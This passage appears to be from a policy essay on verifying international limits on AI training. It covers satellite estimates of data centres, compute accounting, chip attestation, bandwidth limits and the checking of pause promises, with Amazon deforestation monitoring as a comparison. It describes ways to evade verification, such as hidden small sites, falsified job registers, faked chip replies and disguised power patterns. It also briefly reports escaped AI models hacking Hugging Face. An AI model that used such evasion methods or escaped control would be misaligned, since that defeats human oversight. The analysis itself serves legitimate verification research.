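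The uncertainty grows with each step. An observer who knows the chip and how well it is used, but estimates power from the cooling, is probably right to within a factor of 1.4. If the chip could be either a B200 or a 910C, the speed per megawatt varies by a factor of 2.5, or about 1.6 either side of the middle. If the chips could be achieving anything from 30% to 60% of their top speed, that adds about 1.4 either side. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of squares, here of their logarithms:

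√(ln² 1.4 + ln² 1.6 + ln² 1.4) ≈ 0.67, and e^0.67 ≈ 2.

Not knowing the chip raises the error from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.8, and not knowing the efficiency then raises it to 2. For the 100 MW site, the central estimate is about 17 days, but anything from 9 days to 5 weeks would fit the evidence. This assumes that all the chips work on one training run.

### When images contradicted announcements

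In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter, so the announcement was accurate. Khazna's next announcement, a press release of 21 April 2025, wrongly reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared it with an image from 3 April that showed unfinished foundations. The steel was still incomplete in late August.

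According to the study, the company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But it had also first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it gave December 2026 for the first phase. A rival government that believed the first announcement would have expected the computing power more than a year too early. Exaggerated capacity can damage an agreement if it frightens the other side into building faster, although most verification worries are about hidden capacity.

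Aerial photographs revealed a possible breach of the rules at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken for an environmental law group in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

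The limit was easy to check because it applied to the number of turbines, which are large and stand outdoors, and the company answered to authorities that could refuse it a permit. Checking would be harder abroad, since a plane needs permission to fly over another country. The study argues that a satellite could also have counted the turbines.

Colossus also shows how far estimates of power can differ. The local utility had published the locations and capacities of two substations, one of them 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as that one, so analysts could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

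### How much the public datasets cover

Epoch AI's public dataset of AI data centres began with little more than a dozen sites in November 2025. By July 2026 it covered more than 60, with about 27% of the world's AI computing power, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites and 44% in mid-September. The latest version covers 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts for computing, and its share of the world's AI computing power was 46% on 3 December.

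The last 13 sites raised the share by only two points, because companies kept installing chips elsewhere. The 46% is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The analysts divide the computing power they have located by an estimate of all the AI chips ever sold, and both figures could be wrong.

Much of the missing half is probably not hidden. The dataset mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the largest ones, so it misses many data centres below 100 MW that together hold a lot of chips. Most of its entries are in the United States.

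Other datasets cover more places in less detail. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, using the money invested as a stand-in for computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a commercial database from the research firm SemiAnalysis that follows more than 1,000 facilities in China, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. The database does not yet separate AI computing from the rest, and only paying customers can see the full data.

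Forest monitoring is far more complete, because data centres have no yearly survey like PRODES. A large data centre is easier to see than most clearings. The Ajman building, for example, was to cover 10 hectares, more than three times the smallest patch that DETER reports. But a bare patch in a forest is suspicious in itself, whereas a survey of new construction would flag every new factory and warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists regards automatic detection of data centres as still mostly an idea.

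Even a complete yearly survey might be too slow to catch some data centres under construction, when images are most informative. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an annual image would usually catch them during construction. But in China, according to Everlyn and colleagues, builders routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in less than 12 months, so some could first appear as finished buildings.

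### Huawei's site at Horinger

Chinese sites are the hardest test of the public methods. Only three of the 60 or so sites in the July dataset were in China. Everlyn and colleagues point out that published estimates of the country's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Official totals can also mislead outsiders. South China Morning Post's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that a Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) counts simpler calculations than the international supercomputer rankings do, and would fall to between 120 and 230 under their stricter standard.

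In November 2026 Cottier and Bye published a detailed estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the buildings in the north zone, which have few cooling towers and so probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for about 286 MW of computing.

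Images can also show signs that the buildings are running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghost images because the blades moved between the slightly different moments at which the camera recorded each colour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a timeline built from such clues. Work on the land began in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and three were running by August 2026. The fourth should start in December.

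Images do not show how many racks are empty, so the analysts used a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole Horinger district. This reduces 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW were in use. They inferred the mix of chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of two either way, much as in the worked example above.

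As a check, they compared the number of chips with Huawei's total sales and found that the site would hold about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March, which is plausible. But this is a weak check, because they had already used the same sales data to decide which chips to assume. It could rule out an impossible number of chips, but it wouldn't show whether half the building was full of something else.

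Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2, 1.475 million H100-equivalents, would put the share between 5% and 6%. Even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power, so the main conclusion holds despite the wide error. But the same evidence could not show whether Horinger complied with a treaty limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site.

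By Cottier and Bye's figures, almost nine-tenths of the 910C chips were outside Horinger. They searched broadly across China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. If they are right, Chinese AI computing is spread over many sites of modest size, which are harder to count from above than a few very large ones.

### Undeclared sites

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. An inspector has to confirm that a party's declared computing obeys the rules, and that there is no undeclared computing, including in hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. They treat satellite images as a supplement for the second task, less robust than the main methods, which rely on chips, monitoring devices and people.

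Small sites are the most obvious gap. By the arithmetic above, 5,000 B200s would draw about 10 MW and reach 10^26 FLOP in under four months, and about 1,600 could do it in a year on little more than 3 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers may learn to spread one training run over several sites of about 5,000 chips. They expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres while they are legal, and to move to scattered ones if a treaty bans them. This would be displacement in the Brazilian sense, but splitting up would limit a developer less than a rancher, because linked small sites could still train one large model.

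A small data centre can also be hard to identify when it occupies part of an office or industrial building, because it may have none of the usual outdoor equipment. A state could deliberately conceal a site, and there is little public evidence on how often this would succeed, because the known tests all involve sites whose owners were not trying very hard to hide them.

The chips that companies have already installed may be the most difficult problem. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that companies had bought more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to estimates from financial reports and analysts. An agreement could track new chips from the factory, but it would also need an inventory of existing chips, which at first would consist largely of what their owners chose to declare. PRODES had mapped the remaining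 forest before Brazil began to punish people for clearing it, but there is no comparable map of AI chips.

### Other ways to find them

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few factories to watch, and chips need tracking whichever building they end up in. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to a chip and time its replies to estimate its location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within one thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Both methods need the owner's cooperation, and the second also needs chips that are much harder to tamper with, because someone who extracted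 a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

Without cooperation, an observer can still compare the number of chips sold with the number located, but this reveals only large discrepancies. If the estimate of 907,000 Ascend 910Cs sold were wrong by 10%, the error would be about 91,000 chips, nearly as many as Horinger holds, so the comparison could not reveal a hidden site with 5,000 chips. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which a count of chips in China would miss. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that enforcing American policy requires something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require sellers of computing power to identify their customers.

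A large site's electricity use is harder to hide than its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares the power use of a one-gigawatt site to that of about a million American homes. At that rate, a 100 MW site uses as much power as 100,000 homes, which a grid operator would certainly notice, but a 10 MW site uses as much as 10,000 and could pass for a factory or a new suburb. A foreign observer would need the grid's records or have to infer the load from power lines and substations.

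Spending can also reveal a data centre. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, a 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all five publish accounts. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is private, and Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it occupies about a fifth of China's data centre capacity, nearly all of it rented. If a government paid for a secret site from its defence budget, the spending would be even harder to trace.

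People who work on a hidden site might report it, as the Kayapó reported the land grabbers in Pará. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to work. Baker and colleagues are less confident, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The more hopeful view seems right for a large campus, which needs thousands of builders, suppliers and technicians, but a few thousand chips in an existing building might need only a small, carefully chosen staff. Baker and colleagues also consider national intelligence agencies, which could gather evidence without the other side's consent.

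Using several checks together is better than relying on one, but the improvement is easy to overestimate because the checks often miss the same sites. A small site has few fans, few chips, a modest electricity bill and few people who could talk. If images, chip counts, electricity records and informants each had a 50% chance of missing a site, and the failures were independent, only one site in 16 would escape all four. Because the failures tend to overlap, the actual share would be higher.

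## Checking what the computers are used for

An observer who had found every AI data centre in the world and counted its chips could check a promise about the number or size of data centres. The count would be little help in checking a cap on training, a pause or a delayed release, because developers train models and answer customers' questions on the same chips.

Training a model and using it to answer questions look different inside the building. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and share their changes to its weights after every batch, so they exchange enormous amounts of data. To answer questions, a small group of chips can hold a whole copy of the model, and little but text leaves the group. The two are harder to tell apart in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises on tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. Chips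 then spend much of their time running the model to produce those attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers.

IBAMA has to consult permit records to tell legal clearing from illegal. Checking what AI computers are used for depends almost entirely on similar records, and the party under suspicion holds them.

### What each level of access can show

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by the access they require. Some, such as remote sensing and energy monitoring, need little or no consent, some need permission to inspect, and some need rules about the chips themselves. Later papers keep roughly this order and explain in more detail how the methods would work. The assessments in the last column mostly follow two of these sources, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart.

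| Access | Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Power patterns | That a site is busy, perhaps with what | Weak against a party that disguises its work |
| None | Public releases and tests of public models | When a model came out and what it can do | In use |
| None | Reports from insiders | Any breach the insider knows about | Ready, but results depend on loyalty |
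| Cooperation without visitors | Declarations | What the party admits | Ready, but needs checking |
| Cooperation without visitors | Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Cooperation without visitors | Signed usage records | What a particular chip ran | Parts exist, with serious security gaps |
| Cooperation without visitors | Devices on network links | Whether a group of chips ran only declared work | Needs new devices and software |
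| Visits | Chip counts, cameras, interviews, company records | Whether declarations match the site | Could begin at once |

Network devices don't fit neatly into the middle group. The inspected party could install them itself, using equipment that both sides had examined, but the other side would want someone to check that no cable bypassed them.

Power use is the main sign of a site's activity that can be measured from outside the building. Chips in a training run start and stop calculating together, so their power use should rise and fall in steps, while power use from serving customers should follow the working day. That difference might be enough to tell what an honest site is doing. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult with a well-resourced state, which could run pointless calculations to smooth the pattern. Inspectors would do better with temporary access to the code, because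 they could learn the power pattern of each kind of work. Satellites could not measure power use directly, only heat each time they passed over.

An insider can explain what a computing job was for, which no instrument does. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes that are narrow in scope and not public, and they treat protecting whistleblowers from the state as a separate problem. A Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret government project to a foreign inspector would be in far more danger than the Kayapó were when they went to IBAMA's office.

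AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware, as they do at nuclear plants and banks. It claims that an unapproved training run would then be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of air-traffic control. This is plausible for declared sites, but the proposal does nothing about undeclared ones, and owners have strong reasons to refuse the access it requires. Scher and Thiergart argue more carefully that access can often substitute for technology nobody has built yet. People could start counting chips next month, whereas most of the technical methods need years of research.

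### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting is the technical method closest to an auditor's work. A data centre keeps a register of every job its chips have done, the inspector tests whether the register is accurate, and the two sides count the unexplained chip-hours. If there are too few for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

Take the 100 MW site with 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips from the previous section. At 40% of top speed each chip does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, or 7.2 × 10^18 an hour. Then

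share of a year's work needed for one run = 10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 8,760 × 7.2 × 10^18) ≈ 3.2%.

The inspector therefore has to account for about 97% of the site's chip-hours before ruling out even one run of 10^26 FLOP.

To test the register, the inspector picks pieces of declared work at random and repeats them on a separate computer that both sides trust. If 3.2% of the chip-hours were falsely described and the inspector repeated 100 random pieces, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.968^100, or about 4%. A hundred small re-runs could therefore be enough to check 438 million chip-hours.

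But the sum assumes that re-running a job exposes a false entry, and a developer could cheat by listing real jobs and overstating how long they took. If a one-hour job is declared as three hours, the re-run still gives the declared result, and two hours are free for something else. To catch this, the inspector has to calculate how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. They would combine this calculation with power meters, which would also expose chips that are running while the register lists them as idle.

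Repeating the work on the same model can produce different text even when the inspected side is honest, because computers round decimal numbers and chips that add up a long list in a different order get a slightly different total. The separate computer that repeats the work would also hold the inspected side's secret code and data, and Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both governments trust this far "a tall order".

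Even with an accurate register, people could disagree about what counts as one run. A developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, save the weights, and declare the continuation as a new run starting from an existing model. To prevent this, the register would have to record which model each job started from, and the rule would have to count the compute from all stages together.

A company can use the same accounting for a different kind of promise. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the hours of every job, with the user, chips, model and data, and label the job as research into better capabilities or as something else. In its example, such research takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026,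 similarly proposes that laboratories report how they divide their computing and that outside evaluators check the figures.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a reason to cheat. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, the error would hardly matter for a rule about shares, since a declared 20% might really be 26%, still far below 66%. It would be far too large for a cap on single runs, because 6% of a year's computing at the site above is enough for almost two runs of 10^26 FLOP.

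### Records from the chips and limits on their connections

A register can be wrong if the person who writes it makes mistakes or lies, so several proposals would have the chips write it instead. A chip can use a secret key to sign each record it produces. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. If the record includes a fingerprint of the chip's memory, a short code that changes when any of the contents change, the developer must later produce a program and a model with the same fingerprint. Inspectors can then learn whether the declaration was true without collecting the weights of every model.

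Using security features on the chips to prove what they ran could leave the smallest margin of error of any method that Baker and colleagues examine, though it would prove nothing about a chip missing from the list. Some of these features already exist because companies want them to protect data. But they were designed to resist thieves and curious cloud providers, and under a treaty they would have to resist the government of the country where the chip sits. China would also have to believe that American-designed chips contained no back door, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's. Nobody can yet scan finished chips at scale to confirm that their circuits match the published design. Chips too insecure for this purpose might have to be taken out of use.

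An alternative is to put a separate secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips that chip can exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart list this among the quicker options, estimating that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

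Inspectors could also tap the network to read the traffic between chips. This would reveal a good deal about the work, but the traffic includes pieces of the model, so the tap would have to analyse it without passing on any secrets. A cruder method, which doesn't require reading the traffic, is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can serve customers but cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run.

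Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, the group sends out about half a megabyte a second, well under a limit of 10 megabytes a second. On its own, the group would need about 12 years to do 10^26 operations. To train a model together, groups would have to exchange their changes to the whole model. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight and 10,000 rounds of exchange, each group would have to send 2 × 10^16 bytes, which would take 63 years at 10 megabytes a second.

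Those figures are invented, and better engineering could quickly shorten the 63 years. Compressing the exchanges a hundredfold would cut the time to about eight months, and also exchanging a tenth as often would cut it to 23 days. Training might suffer, but research into training across distant sites aims to make this kind of compressed, infrequent exchange work. The limit also doesn't stop groups from producing practice attempts for reinforcement learning, which need little traffic. Even so, the limit requires only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, and the inspector can understand all of it, though people must visit to check the cables.

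Neither government could rely on the chip-based methods today. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect cheats to evade these methods until research is much further along. Their claims also cover only thousands of chips working for months, so they do not address small hidden sites.

### Public releases and private use

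A rule about release is easier to check, because the company has to tell its customers that a new model exists. Anyone can note the date, buy access and start testing. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, regularly tests public models. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

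If the rule requires safety tests before release, the observer must know that the company tested the same model it later sold. A fingerprint of the weights would confirm this. Scher and Thiergart describe running the tests inside a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, which keeps the model hidden from the tester and the questions hidden from the developer. They expect simple versions soon, though perhaps not ones that could withstand a determined state. They are less hopeful about the tests themselves, which may not show what a government wants to know even when nobody cheats.

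When a company uses an AI model only internally, outsiders have almost no evidence of it. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its models' progress that included three it had never released, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news service 机器之心, describes the November model as a marked jump in ability over Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Outsiders could date the August model only because Anthropic chose to publish the date about four months later. Two weeks before Anthropic published its charts, OpenAI had revealed an unreleased model of its own in the same way.

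No satellite or customer would have noticed these models. To monitor private use, inspectors would have to know where every copy was running, and a copy fits on a few disks. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing one data centre so well that the weights cannot leave it, and then watching that data centre closely.

### A pause that outsiders could try to check

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced several restraints that the company had placed on itself. He did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also sets out principles for AI legislation. Three of the restraints make good test cases because one concerns training, one concerns release and one concerns use inside the company.

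Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph that moves the start from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay.

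An outsider could confirm none of this. The chips that would have trained the model can serve customers or run experiments during the delay, so the buildings would still give off heat. The original start date was a private plan, and part of the delay had already passed when Amodei announced it. The eventual release date will not help much either, since a six-week delay is hard to detect in the months between starting to train a model and selling it. An evaluator inside the company could do far better by comparing the plans from October with the register of jobs for November and December. They would want to know what size of run counts as pretraining the next model, which the paragraph does not specify.

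Even careful readers can confuse promises about pretraining with promises about release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, although the paragraph in the essay is about pretraining. An inspector working from the news report would have checked the release instead of pretraining.

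The pause in general release is the easiest to confirm. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would hold back new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anyone with an account can check for a new model, so a breach would be public within minutes. But the pause in "general release" may still allow a release to selected customers, which might not be public. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a model is ready and held back or still unfinished, so they cannot know whether the pause delayed a release. Nor can they judge when the filters are good enough, since Anthropic sets that standard and measures itself against it.

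The 14-day wait applies before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Outsiders cannot observe the wait, because they do not know when the model was finished and would not see an engineer query it on day three. Reports also describe the wait differently. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it covers using a model to improve future ones, while Johnson describes using a model to train them, which is narrower, and calls the arrangement an experiment.

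Dean and Larsen think their logs could help verify waits of this kind. If each entry names the model and the purpose, an auditor can find the first research job that used the new model and count the days between the model's completion and that job. But ten researchers could learn a lot from a new model in an afternoon while using a negligible share of the company's chips, so adding up chip-hours would not reveal the breach. A record of who had permission to use the model, and from what date, would be better evidence. That record would still depend on honest labels, since staff who may use the model for safety work can also ask it about capabilities.

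Two of the three promises therefore depend on people inside the building, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have what Amodei calls "employee-like access" to its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what the public can expect from such access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

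That is more honest than silent editing, but readers of the METR report still have to trust METR, whereas INPE's critics could download the same images and look at the same patch of forest. A rival company might be willing to trust METR, but a Chinese ministry probably would not.

When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, it said there would need to be a credible way to show that the leading laboratories had really slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. One of those critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after some earlier, temporary slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

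Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that American restraint alone will not be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. If he is right, the evaluators' work at Anthropic is useful practice for the much harder job of inspecting a host that has not invited them.

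### When the count of operations stops tracking the danger

A cap on FLOP relies on the number of operations being a useful guide to how capable, and so how dangerous, a model will be. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a strong reason to doubt this on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with much less, including models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports his explanation that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, which get more ability out of each operation.

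Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in a little over two years, or in about 15 months if the gain were sixfold. The capability that a treaty's fixed cap was meant to prevent would eventually need less compute than the cap allows.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some plans would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them, and smaller, unwatched clusters may soon be big enough. A reply from another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, which may well have used more than 10^26. That is a fair reading of McCandlish's words, and it would mean that the threshold still catches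 the top of the range. It would not catch everything that matters. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 line had left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that escaped AI models had hacked, outside the rules.

Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended regulating large developers at a threshold of 10^25, which the European Union already uses. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more models from Anthropic than from most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A domestic threshold is easy to administer, since developers report their own totals and the threshold only determines which of them have extra duties.

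If a treaty included a ban, setting the threshold at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 would make hidden sites harder to find, because they could be a tenth of the size. At the speeds used earlier, 5,000 B200s drawing 10 MW need about 116 days for 10^26 FLOP, and 500 drawing 1 MW could complete 10^25 in the same time. A government has some hope of finding a 10 MW building, but a 1 MW load could belong to an ordinary office block.

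The official deforestation rate became less accurate in a similar way after 2008, perhaps because landholders had learned to avoid PRODES. An AI training threshold can fail without any evasion, because a company that makes its training more efficient for purely commercial reasons can fall below it. The error also grows as efficiency improves, since companies can train more capable models under the same threshold, whereas a hectare that PRODES misses in 2026 is no more damaging than one it missed in 2010.

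OpenAI has suggested a different measure. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how badly a raw model predicts the next token of a text:

loss = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

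A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity, a more intuitive version of the same measure, is e^loss. Here it is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Because loss measures the result of training, it reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. This is why the measure appeals to a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

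In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's published figures and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, indicators of the models' capabilities showed no comparable acceleration. Researchers do not agree on why.

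Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In his figures, reported by Radar Digital, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own. This would be displacement, as when a rancher switches from felling forest to burning it.

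Verifying loss would also be awkward. Customers get the finished model, so an inspector would have to ask for the raw one. The companies currently test on different texts, so their loss figures can't be compared directly. A shared test text would have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train on it.

Anthropic prefers a mixture of measures that cover what the finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI already does. These track the danger much more closely than a count of operations does. All of them require testers to have direct access to the model, and the last also requires someone to observe a company at work. A state that tolerates satellites overhead because it cannot stop them might never agree to let foreigners examine its best model.

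The strongest argument for keeping compute rules is that a rival can estimate the chips in a large building without permission, even if only to within a factor of two, and early enough to prevent a model from being trained. McCandlish himself insists that compute remains essential to AI research. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take chips, so limiting a laboratory's total research computing would slow the algorithmic progress that undermines a cap on single training runs. Amodei discusses such a limit in his essay but is more enthusiastic about pausing models that lack adequate safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to build them.

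Inspectors could then use compute as Brazil uses DETER's alerts, to choose where to look, and rely on tests of the models to determine whether anything is wrong. A treaty that also set a hard cap would have to lower it on a schedule. With the threefold yearly gain supposed above, a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 2027 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029. The negotiators would need to know the real rate of improvement, and the people who know it best work for the companies whose training the treaty would limit.

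## Responding when the violator is a state

IBAMA can burn a tractor in Altamira because the tractor's owner is subject to Brazilian law. A government could destroy a rival state's data centre only through sabotage or war. But governments have some experience responding to events on land they do not control. Norway and the European Union have both tied money or trade to what satellites show in other countries' forests.

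### The Amazon Fund

Brazil created the Amazon Fund in 2008 to collect donations in return for clearing less forest. Norway has given most of the money, with Germany a distant second. BNDES, Brazil's national development bank, spends it on projects such as fire brigades and land registration.

The PRODES rate determines how much the fund may raise. For 2008, the environment ministry compared the rate with the average for 1996 to 2005, which was about 1.95 million hectares a year. People had cleared 1.29 million hectares, or 0.66 million fewer. The ministry counted 100 tonnes of carbon in each hectare of forest, which makes 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and valued each tonne at $5:

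0.66 million hectares × 367 tonnes × $5 ≈ $1.2 billion.

The fund's technical committee attested to the reduction in December 2009, according to Pick-upau's *Fall in deforestation enhances the donation of resources to the Amazon Fund* (2009). This set a ceiling on donations, but nobody had promised to donate that much.

Brazil measured its own performance. INPE supplied the deforestation rate, the ministry converted it into emissions, and a technical committee of unpaid scientists reviewed the ministry's method, as The Rio Times' *What is the Amazon Fund* explains. Donors accepted this because anyone could download the maps. When clearing rose in 2015 and 2016, Norway cut its next payment by more than half, and neither side disputed the figures.

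The break in 2019 was about who controlled the fund. Bolsonaro's government wanted to change how the fund spent its money, and on 28 June it let the technical and steering committees lapse. Norway suspended its payments on 15 August, arguing that Brazil had no right to abolish the committees without the donors' consent. Brazil would have earned nothing for 2019 anyway, because clearing that year exceeded the period's reference level of about 8,100 square kilometres.

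The fund kept paying for projects it had approved before the freeze, disbursing $33 million in 2019, $41 million in 2020 and $36 million in 2021, down from $64 million in 2018 (Amazon Fund, 2023). But it approved no new projects for four years, and clearing kept rising. Withholding money was the donors' only form of pressure, and it had little effect on a president who regarded foreign money as interference.

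Lula's government restored the Amazon Fund's steering committee in January 2023. Britain has since pledged £80 million, according to GIZ's *Amazon Fund for forest conservation and climate protection* (2024). In November 2026 Norway rewarded Brazil's record low deforestation with 600 million kroner, according to its Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation* (2026). That brings total donations to R$5.64 billion, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Noruega doa R$ 350 milhões ao Fundo Amazônia na COP 31* (2026). Payment by results can encourage a government that already wants to protect the forest, but the four years from 2019 suggest that it does little to restrain one that does not.

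### Norway and Indonesia

In May 2010, Norway made Indonesia a similar offer, worth up to $1 billion. Indonesia agreed to stop issuing new permits to clear natural forest and peatland for two years, to set up an agency for the programme, and to build a system for measuring its emissions. Norway was to start paying for results once the system worked.

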